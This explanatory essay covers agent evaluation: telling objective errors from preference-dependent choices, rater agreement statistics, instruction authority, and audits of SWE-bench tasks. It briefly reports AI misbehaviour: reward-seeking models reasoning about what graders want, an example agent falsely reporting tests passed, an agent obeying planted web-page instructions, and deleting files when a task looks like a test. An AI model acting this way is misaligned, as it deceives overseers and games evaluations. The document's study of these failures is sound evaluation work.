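# Telling agent errors from matters of preference in evaluation

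## What graders judge and why they disagree

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to search, edit files, make bookings and talk with the person it works for. People who build or buy agents evaluate them by setting tasks and marking each attempt as passed or failed. A fail can mean that the agent made a mistake or that it made a reasonable choice the grader happened not to want, and the two look identical in a table of scores.

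In an invented run, a traveller asks a travel company's booking agent for a flight to Lisbon on 12 June. The traveller also wants a refund for an older booking to Porto, which is useless now that a conference has moved. The agent books a flight on 13 June, picks an aisle seat, cancels the Porto trip and refunds the fare. The traveller complains about the date and the seat. They prefer a window, but neither the request nor the customer profile included a seat preference. A manager at the company complains about the refund. The company's rules allow refunds after "a serious change of circumstances", and nobody has written down whether a moved conference counts as one.

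The traveller is the user, who gives the agent its task. The company is the deployer, which runs the agent and sets its policy. The specification is everything the agent is told or can be expected to find out about what these two want: the request, the refund rules, and any conventions visible in the booking system. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, its actions and what it saw during the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this record from the outcome, the state when the run ends, because an agent can write that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

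Anthropic divides graders, which issue the verdicts, into code, language models and people. Code might run hidden tests or check the final state. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it tends to reject valid variations that its author did not foresee. On the Lisbon run, a state check would catch the 13 June date every time, but it would fail the aisle seat only if the author had put a window seat in the expected record. A language model, often given a rubric (a written list of criteria), handles open-ended work better than code does. However, it may return a different verdict the next time, and developers have to calibrate it against human experts. Those experts are slow and expensive, and even they could not settle the refund from the written rules alone.

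### The assumption of one correct verdict

Most agent evaluation assumes that each run has one correct verdict, which a good grader finds. This assumption is clearest in benchmarks designed to make it true. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a single expected state and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts.

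That comparison is fair only if a single final state can be right, so the authors revised the scripts until they believed this held. If a script left out the payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might name a different card on each attempt, and even a faultless agent would produce different final databases. The authors ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with low or zero success. They acknowledge that the tasks take slow, careful writing in exchange for fast, objective scoring. An agent can still get full marks if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

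Anthropic turns the same assumption into advice, recommending tasks on which two domain experts, working separately, would give the same verdict. That is easy for the travel date. A task writer could settle the seat by adding a line about windows to the script, but real travellers often leave such details out, and a benchmark without gaps cannot test how an agent handles them. Even a careful script doesn't guarantee that everyone wants the same outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result a better solution for the user, but an airline might disagree.

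### Why raters disagree

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces variation in human labels to ambiguous items, divergent interpretations and simple mistakes. All three could occur in the Lisbon run. A reviewer who passes the booking without noticing the 13 June date has made a mistake, and would admit it on a second look. The refund rule can be read two ways, so even the most careful reviewers could disagree about it. Two reviewers may agree on every fact about the seat and on what the traveller asked for, but still judge the choice differently because one thinks an agent should never choose a seat without asking and the other thinks any seat will do.

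Slips are probably common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency will come from real uncertainty about hard items, so the figure is a poor estimate of carelessness. Still, a single verdict is weak evidence of what a person thinks.

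Chew and colleagues write the ordinary view of labelling as a sum:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ is $Y_{ijt}$, and the item's one true label is $\mu_j$. The difference between them is error, which comes from the item's difficulty ($\beta_j$), the rater's steady habits ($\rho_i$) and momentary noise ($\sigma_{ijt}$). A rater who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next shows momentary noise. But if one rater says both times that "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and another says both times that it isn't, the model gives each rater a separate true label, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how that rater reads that item.

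The choice of view changes what the data seem to show. Chew and colleagues fitted a model under each view to 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. When they took the consensus label as the truth, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they instead counted a label as wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the variation between items fell to 0.05 and the variation between annotators rose to 1.19. Four annotators are too few to estimate the 1.19 precisely, but the reversal is large. The data come from *VariErr NLI* (2024), which treats a label as an error when nobody who gave it still stands by it, a test discussed later with the methods for collecting ratings.

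Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for valid differences between annotators. It covers plausible variation among people giving their best judgment, whether the item is ambiguous, the people differ, or several answers are correct. The refund and seat cases both fall under it. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be correct. The term excludes slips of attention, and Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, also exclude misread instructions, misclicks and trouble with the interface. They describe how researchers first discarded variation as noise and later used it to improve models, and they argue for preserving it as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of the title). An evaluator doesn't have to accept that argument to stop counting valid differences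 as mistakes.

How much variation to expect between graders depends on the question. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) place whole labelling tasks on a scale of subjectivity. At one end are things anyone can observe, such as a word count, where a deviating answer is probably wrong. In the middle are judgments that guidelines can define well but that still leave some reasonable disagreement. At the other end, raters have to draw on their own experience and beliefs. A single agent run, such as a booking, can involve both an observable date and a debatable refund, so it makes more sense to place each reported fault on the scale than the whole run.

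Whether a task is ambiguous may depend on how graders are asked to judge it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge pairs of chatbot replies to 720 conversations, with two students per conversation. The students scored each reply from 1 to 5 and picked the better of the pair. The items that split raters badly in one format were mostly different from those that split them in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 is complete. Very few items were ambiguous under every set-up. Chance must account for part of this, since each item had only two raters, but evaluators should still check how they put the question before they call a task ambiguous.

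### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is luck. If nearly every run passes, two raters who hand out passes without reading anything will match most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, in the proportions that rater actually used. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

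Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 runs, with these results:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: pass | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: fail | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 85 of the 100 runs, so raw agreement is 85%. With pass rates of 88% and 87%, they would by chance both pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the runs and both fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%, for a total chance agreement of 78.12%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

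The 85% agreement is high and the kappa of 0.31 is low, but both are correct. Kappa is low because the raters rarely agreed on fails. Of the 20 runs that at least one rater failed, both failed only 5. If passes and fails had been about equally common, the same 15 disagreements would have given a kappa near 0.70. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, a model judge and coded checks agreed on 93.1% of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.85. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about 54%, so neither verdict can have dominated there as passes do in the table.

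Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement that chance would produce, subtracted from 1. It works for any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and on ordered scales can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one. With two raters and a pass/fail question the calculation is short. The raters in the example gave 200 labels, 175 passes and 25 fails, and split on 15 runs:

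$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(200 - 1) \times 15}{175 \times 25} \approx 0.32$$

That is close to kappa, as expected, because the two raters' label proportions barely differ in this table. Alpha calculates chance agreement from both raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's own proportions.

Kraus and Kroll recommend chance-corrected scores over percentages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both, because alpha and kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if the judges usually agree. Reporting both seems better for agent runs, ideally alongside the full table. How to correct for chance is itself a modelling choice. Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable on lopsided labels, is about 0.81 for the same 100 runs. There is also no safe threshold for these scores. A kappa of 0.31 is "fair" on a widely used scale from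 1977, but James notes that the scale's cut-offs are not universally accepted and that critics find fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks.

None of these coefficients gives the reason for a disagreement. In the example, kappa would be 0.31 whether the graders split on the 15 runs because of slips or because of honest differences over refunds. Dsouza and Kovatchev make the same point about their own data. High agreement can also mislead. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who focused so much on agreement when classifying television violence that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

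### What a mixed score does

Raters A and B disagree on 15 of the same 100 runs, yet they would report nearly identical pass rates of 88% and 87%. A team that requires both raters to pass a run would report 80%, and a team that requires only one would report 95%. Without knowing why the raters disagree on those 15 runs, nobody can say which figure best describes the agent's ability.

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic reports that a researcher then found ambiguous task descriptions, tasks with random elements that no one could reproduce exactly, and a check that rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the fixes and with a less restrictive set-up around the model. Because the set-up also changed, the 53-point rise cannot all be attributed to grading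 faults.

Running a grader again does not expose faults that recur on every run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that computes the right values but saves them as result.csv when the grader looks for results.csv. The agent fails every time it is graded, so the grader is consistent, but the score of zero does not reflect the correct values the agent computed. Whether the agent also made a mistake depends on whether it was told the file name.

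Developers also train models on graders' verdicts, and a score that mixes errors with preferences does lasting damage there. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human preferences between chatbot replies. Annotators diverged on more than 30% of the examples, and over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an underspecified request. Reward models, which learn from such data to score replies during training, gave one reply a clearly higher score on these examples, much as they did where annotators agreed. A chatbot trained on those scores learns to serve one kind of user. The study covered conversations, not agent runs, but a booking agent trained on scores from a grader who prefers window seats could similarly learn to book them for everyone.

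A capable model may also work out who is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model a reward-seeker if it directly targets its grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers intended. Researchers have found training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoning explicitly about what the grader wants, without special prompting.

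## A rule for separating errors from preferences

In the Lisbon run, the traveller complained about the date and the seat, and the manager complained about the refund. To sort these complaints, an evaluator can list the admissible readings of the specification, which are the ways a competent person with only the agent's information could reasonably have understood the job. One admissible reading is that the traveller wants to fly on 12 June and will take any seat. Reading the request as "some time around 12 June" is inadmissible, because it named a day and nothing in it indicated that another would do.

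The evaluator then gives each disputed action or result one of four verdicts:

- objective error, if it is unacceptable under every admissible reading
- correct, if it is acceptable under every admissible reading
- preference-dependent, if it is acceptable under some admissible readings and unacceptable under others
- undetermined, if the records do not show what the agent knew or what it did

This rule is a synthesis, not a published standard. The most similar criterion comes from coding benchmarks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) ask whether every correct fix by a competent developer would pass the hidden tests.

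Under the rule, the 13 June flight is an objective error. The seat is preference-dependent, since the same request could come from someone who will sit anywhere or from someone who always wants a window. The refund is also preference-dependent, because "a serious change of circumstances" may or may not cover a moved conference.

An agent can still make an objective error when nobody knows which reading of a policy the company intended. Suppose the rules allow only full refunds, and the agent refunds half the fare. If a moved conference qualifies for a refund, the traveller is due the whole fare, and if it doesn't, the traveller is due nothing, so half is wrong under either reading.

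In symbols, let $R(S)$ be the set of admissible readings of a specification $S$, and let $a(x, r)$ be 1 if the result $x$ is acceptable under the reading $r$ and 0 if it is not. Then:

$$
\text{verdict}(x) = \begin{cases}
\text{objective error} & \text{if } a(x,r) = 0 \text{ for every } r \in R(S) \\
\text{correct} & \text{if } a(x,r) = 1 \text{ for every } r \in R(S) \\
\text{preference-dependent} & \text{otherwise}
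\end{cases}
$$

"Undetermined" is not in the formula because it applies when the evaluator does not know $S$ or $x$. The formula also needs at least one admissible reading. If two instructions contradict each other and neither takes priority, no result can satisfy both, so the task is broken and evaluators can learn nothing about the agent from a fail.

### How new information changes a verdict

Suppose the customer profile had contained the line "window seats only". That would rule out the reading that allows any seat, and the same aisle seat would be an objective error. If the line had been "aisle seats only", the seat would be correct. A clarification $c$ only removes readings, so $R(S + c)$ is a subset of $R(S)$. It can make a preference-dependent choice either correct or an error, but it cannot make an objective error correct, because a result that fails under every reading also fails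 under the ones that remain.

An action that would have been an error can become correct if the user changes the request before the agent acts. If a traveller writes "make it the 13th" before the agent books, they have replaced part of the specification. So when a user's remark seems to excuse an error, the evaluator should find out whether the user changed the request or whether the original list of acceptable readings of it was too short.

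The traveller in the example mentioned the window only after the agent had booked, so the complaint cannot count against that run. It can count against the next run if the company stores it where the agent will look. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. For an agent with a memory, the task specification may therefore include a remark from months ago.

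An agent's guess about what would please the user is weaker evidence than the user's words. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new edition's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If the agent had booked 13 June because the fare was lower and it was sure the traveller would be grateful, the booking would still be an error. The agent could have mentioned the saving and let the traveller choose.

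The fourth verdict covers gaps in the evidence. If the log includes the final booking but not the traveller's phone call, a reviewer cannot tell whether the traveller asked for a window. Better logging would settle that question, but it would not settle the refund case, where the reviewer has seen everything the agent saw and still finds two ways to read the policy.

An earlier edition of the Model Spec, from October 2025, notes that ChatGPT may truncate a conversation that has grown too long, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see (OpenAI, 2025). The traveller might ask for a window seat in the first message, and the agent might book an aisle seat two hours later. The product as a whole has then made an error, because the traveller stated the wish. But if the log does not record what text the model had when it booked the seat, an evaluator cannot tell whether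 the model itself made an error, because the software around it may have dropped the message.

### Whose word counts

A stated wish rules out interpretations only if the person stating it has the right to decide the matter. The traveller can choose the seat but cannot change the company's refund policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a ranking of whose instructions take priority for their models. OpenAI calls the deployer a "developer" and Anthropic calls it an "operator", but the role is the same in most agent products.

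The 2025 Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come only from the document itself, and neither deployers nor users can override them. Most prohibit things such as breaking the law or contributing to catastrophic risks. OpenAI can also set system rules, which can vary between products but which deployers and users cannot override either. Deployers can decide anything these two levels leave open, and users can decide the rest but cannot override deployers' instructions.

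OpenAI's own defaults rank below these levels, and some are easier to override than others. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, but context, background knowledge or the user's history can also override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentioned swearing. A grader who marks the swearing in that response as an error is enforcing a default that no longer applies.

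Some of the finer provisions help with agent runs. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so the agent should use the last date the traveller gave. Web pages, files and other tool outputs have no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to them. Lower-level content should not influence how the model interprets higher-level principles. By the same logic, if a traveller insists that a moved conference is obviously "a serious change of circumstances", the refund rule can still be read the other way, and only the company can rule that reading out.

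Mowshowitz compared the 2026 edition with an earlier one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. But several matters moved within it or dropped out, and each of these changes affects what a grader may call an error. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style would follow users' preferences more closely. A grader can no longer cite the removed rules to mark down a reply, and unless a deployer or user has asked for a particular style, the complaint is now about a preference.

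The rule on controlling side effects, such as files that an agent changes along the way, moved from root to user level, so a user can explicitly waive it. But Mowshowitz also quotes a new root-level rule that a model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like an evaluation. An OpenAI model that wipes a folder because the environment looks like a test has therefore made an error, even if nobody needed the files.

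*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, sets out a similar order. It names three "principals" whose interests Claude has to balance: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API and the end users. Operators can adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the operator's. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their interests. For example, a travel company could forbid refunds on cheap fares, but it could not have Claude trick travellers into giving up money the company owes them.

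These documents describe how the two companies want their own models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. An evaluator who tests another company's model has to write down which order of authority applies. The order helps only when somebody has given an instruction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. That gives an agent a reason to choose sensibly, but a grader still has no basis for failing one sensible choice and passing another.

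### Turning a preference into an error by writing a rule

A deployer who dislikes an agent's choice can write a rule against it. What this changes can be described with two terms from research on data labelling, "descriptive" and "prescriptive", which Röttger and colleagues (2022) define in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to give their own views, so the labels show what a range of people believe. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply one written view consistently, which suits a dataset that should teach a model a single standard. The researchers argue that dataset builders should choose one approach openly. In their hate speech experiment, raters who applied detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than raters who gave their own opinions.

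Suppose the travel company asks ten managers whether a moved conference justifies a refund, and seven say yes. This descriptive result shows that managers read the policy in two ways, and the three who said no have not made a mistake. The company then adds a line to the policy: "We refund the fare if an event moves and the traveller sends proof." From then on, reviewers annotate prescriptively. A refund without proof is an objective error, and a reviewer who marks one as correct has made a mistake.

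Disagreement therefore means different things under the two approaches. OpenAI works prescriptively when it grades models against the Model Spec. It checks each rubric by having people label hypothetical responses as compliant or noncompliant and comparing their labels with the rubric's verdicts. When the two differ, a reviewer decides whether the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it or the human label is wrong. In a descriptive survey, the reviewer would also need the option of deciding that both sides gave honest opinions and neither is wrong.

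The fairness of a new rule to the agent depends mostly on whether the agent could have known about it. If the company adds the line about proof on Friday, it cannot fairly regrade Thursday's refunds. It also cannot fairly put the line only in the graders' rubric, because the agent's specification would be as vague as before, even though the graders would agree almost perfectly. The resulting score can still be useful if the team labels it as a measure of how often the agent happens to match the company's taste.

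The rule also has to be clear enough to decide the case. "Be sensible about refunds" rules out almost no interpretations, and as Xu and Jurgens note, unclear guidelines make annotators less consistent. The rule must also come from someone with authority over the matter, so a benchmark author who plays the deployer may set a refund policy but may not invent a seat preference that the simulated customer never expresses. A fair rule doesn't have to be wise. If a company instructs its agent to book only morning flights, booking an afternoon flight is an error even if every traveller would have preferred it.

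### Eight agent actions

The table applies the rule to office, travel and coding tasks. All the cases are invented except the file name, which follows the result.csv example from the previous section.

| What the agent did | What the specification contained | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the final version of a report | A request to delete the old draft, with both files clearly labelled | Objective error | Only a different request |
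| Reported that all tests passed without running them | A request to fix a bug and run the tests | Objective error | Nothing, since the report would be false under any request |
| Added travel insurance because text on an airline's web page told it to | A request for a flight | Objective error | A further request from the traveller to follow the airline's recommendations |
| Saved the right values as result.csv | A request for a CSV file, with no file name | Correct | An instruction to use the name results.csv, which would make it an error |
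| Chose an aisle seat | A request for a flight, with nothing about seats | Preference-dependent | A seat preference in the request or profile |
| Named a variable userCount | A project that mixes names like userCount and user_count | Preference-dependent | A style guide that requires one form |
| Wrote a one-page summary | A request for a "short" summary of a 60-page report | Preference-dependent | A word limit |
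| Cancelled a hotel booking | A log that starts after the traveller's phone call | Undetermined | A recording of the call |

The specification left both the file name and the seat open, but they get different verdicts. A competent person who reads a request for a CSV file has no reason to think the name matters, while travellers care about seats so often that a competent booking clerk would recognise the seat as an open question. A grader may dislike the name result.csv, but that counts only if someone could have inferred the preference from the specification. The boundary between "correct" and "preference-dependent" is less sharp than the boundary around errors, and two careful evaluators could disagree about which side the variable name falls on.

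A verdict also doesn't measure how much harm was done. The disputed refund might cost the company several hundred euros, while a wrong file name takes seconds to fix, even though it is an objective error if the instructions gave the right one. A team that wants to weigh failures by harm needs a separate scale.

### Objections to the rule

The rule still requires someone to decide which readings are reasonable. That is as much a matter of judgment as deciding whether the agent did well, but it is easier to check. An evaluator who calls a result preference-dependent has to write down one reading that permits it and one that excludes it, and a colleague can then compare both with the specification. Aggarwal and Hu's method is similar. They ask two language models from different companies to find hidden tests that check for more than the task states. For each requirement that the task leaves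 open, the models must describe a reasonable correct fix that would violate it.

The two models' agreement gives some idea of how far such judgments can be trusted. They agreed on 91% of 206 tasks that earlier audits and agent results had marked as clearly faulty or clearly fine, with a kappa of 0.82. Across two full coding benchmarks, where many cases are less clear, kappa fell to 0.61 and 0.62. When Aggarwal and Hu repeated the same detailed instructions, each model gave the same score on its four-point scale for about 90% of tasks. When they cut the instructions to one paragraph that didn't define the scores, only about two thirds of the scores stayed the same. People who define "reasonable" should therefore get steadier verdicts, though a sizeable minority of cases will remain contested. The two models may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would overstate how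 sound the judgments are.

An evaluator could also present personal taste as a convention, since the specification includes the conventions visible in the agent's environment. The popularity of a choice does not establish that it is a convention. In four tasks from the same study, three human annotators had found no problem with the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 agent submissions passed them. Both models nevertheless flagged the tests for requiring one implementation choice among several, such as a fixed order for a list or the exact wording of an error message. Nearly all the agents had made the required choice, perhaps because they learned from similar code, but a developer who orders the list differently has still solved the problem.

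An evaluator should treat a broken convention as an error only if they can point to where the agent could have found it: a style guide, an automatic check or a consistent pattern in the surrounding files. People who work in the agent's setting are also better judges of its conventions than a general panel is. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and they warn that majority voting can fail on complex tasks where the true experts are outnumbered. This requirement will sometimes excuse an agent that broke a real but unwritten custom, but the deployer can easily fix that by writing the custom down.

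In the definition of an objective error, "every" refers to readings of the task, not to reviewers, so the evaluator doesn't need a threshold for agreement, even though with enough reviewers somebody will defend almost anything. Suppose 19 of 20 competent reviewers reject a result and one accepts it. The evaluator should ask the twentieth what they took the task to mean. If the answer is "I missed the date", the vote was a slip and the result is an objective error. If the answer is an interpretation that fits the specification, the result is preference-dependent, even if no other reviewer shares that interpretation.

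The vote alone cannot separate these cases. If nobody would accept a result on reflection, but each reviewer wrongly accepts it 5% of the time through carelessness, a panel of 20 will contain at least one acceptance with a probability of $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The probability is the same if the reviewers are careful and 5% of competent people would honestly accept the result. Small panels also miss minority readings. Five careful reviewers would all reject a result that 5% of competent people would accept about 77% of the time, and a panel would need 59 careful reviewers to bring that chance below 5%.

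A team running a large evaluation cannot interview everyone who disagrees, so it may have to use a cut-off such as 90% rejection. It should set the number before seeing the results and publish the split with the verdict. The right number depends on whether it is worse to blame an agent for a defensible choice or to excuse a real fault. A rare reading of an instruction also does little to justify a drastic step. If only one competent person in twenty would take "clean up my desktop" as permission to delete every file, an agent that deletes them without asking has committed a fault of conduct, even where the deletion itself counts as preference-dependent.

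## Checking whether the tests demand more than the task says

A result should fail only if it is wrong under every admissible reading of the task. Hidden tests can break this rule by enforcing a detail that the specification leaves open. Such a test is overspecified, and an attempt that meets the specification but fails the test is a wrongly rejected run. Coding benchmarks provide the best evidence of how often this happens, because their tests are public and several teams have reviewed them task by task.

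### How SWE-bench grades a code change

Most of this work concerns *SWE-bench* (2023). *SWE-bench* collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. It kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's test files. At least one test also had to fail before the change and pass after it. That left 2,294 tasks.

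The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but it never sees the tests. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), the benchmark grades the agent's change, or patch, by adding the test changes from the original pull request and running the test files they touch. The patch must pass two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the original fix, check whether the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the original fix, check that the patch has not broken anything else.

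Fail-to-pass tests can demand more than the task says because a developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, often after a discussion that the agent cannot read, and had no reason to allow for other fixes. Alternative fixes are common, though. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches used different code from the developers' patches.

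### The 2024 screening

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting will be removed, using the exact wording the developers chose while discussing the fix. An agent that made the setting work would have solved the reported problem but failed the test.

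OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for such faults. The developers rated, on scales from 0 to 3, whether the issue was underspecified and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI kept the highest rating. It dropped any task with a 2 or a 3, so a single 2 was enough even if the other two ratings were 0. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other faults included, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

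Keeping the highest rating makes sense for this kind of fault, because if one reviewer can describe a correct solution that the tests reject, the tests are unfair, even if two colleagues did not think of it. But one reviewer's mistake can also remove a good task. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous, yet it still let many faulty tasks through.

### What survived the screening

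By early 2026 the best agents solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks the tests were too narrow, enforcing a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they were too wide, checking for functions the description did not mention. The remaining faults fitted neither group.

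The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user wanted the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports it by name. If an agent's patch has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, even if the patch produces exactly the diagram the user wanted. Nobody could have inferred the function's name from the issue, so the agent's choice of another name is correct, like the choice of result.csv when the request gives no file name.

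The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task describes. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers $x$ such that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. If $p$ divides $a$, then $x = 0$ is a solution, but the function omits it. The original pull request fixed this together with two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees only the issue about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

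The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. If no agent could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared the issue in each of the 500 tasks with the pull request that supposedly resolved it. They found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%). Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, 14 (41%) were mismatched, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Under one of their criteria, an issue is incomplete if a maintainer of the project had to ask the reporter for missing information. This criterion is especially useful because it does not rely on a reviewer to imagine what is missing. If a maintainer who knows the code well could not tell what the reporter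 wanted, an agent probably could not either.

But comparing issues with pull requests misses many overspecified tests. Wang and colleagues found only one task whose tests require exact wording that the issue does not give, while OpenAI's smaller sample contained 49 tasks with tests that were too narrow. A pull request can do exactly what the issue describes and still include a test that passes only if the code follows one developer's choices.

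### Why a model that remembers the fix can pass

Some models passed tests that should have been almost impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had put in this category. In django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. It had evidently learned about the original change in training. A skilled developer without that knowledge could have written an equally good fix and failed the tests.

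In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much models remember of Verified. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and human experts compared its answers with the hidden fix. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and in more than 18% the model recalled specific details of the patch or its tests.

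They then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing what it did. The share of tasks that four models solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered it more than any other single change. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise made the agents work longer but did not lower their success rate. The drop therefore seems to have happened because the models lost the benefit of familiarity, not simply because the disguise made the tasks harder.

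Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent may pass an overspecified test without remembering the missing detail, by guessing it or inferring it from the repository. But some agents do remember, so these tests don't lower every score by the same amount. If two agents write equally good code, the one that saw more of the original projects in training will score higher. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

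### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects. Each issue comes with a list of requirements and an interface description, which can include the names the hidden tests use. That should have prevented cases like `get_annotation`, but OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after five months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to check the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and the filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and read nearby code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from the description, the tests and the original fix before looking at the pipeline's analysis. The agent-assisted review counted 200 tasks as broken (27.4%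 of the benchmark), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

The agents needed the repository because it can supply details missing from the instructions. If every similar function in a project returns an empty list when it finds nothing, a developer can infer that a new one should do the same. OpenAI distinguishes this reasonable ambiguity from true underspecification, which reading nearby code can't resolve.

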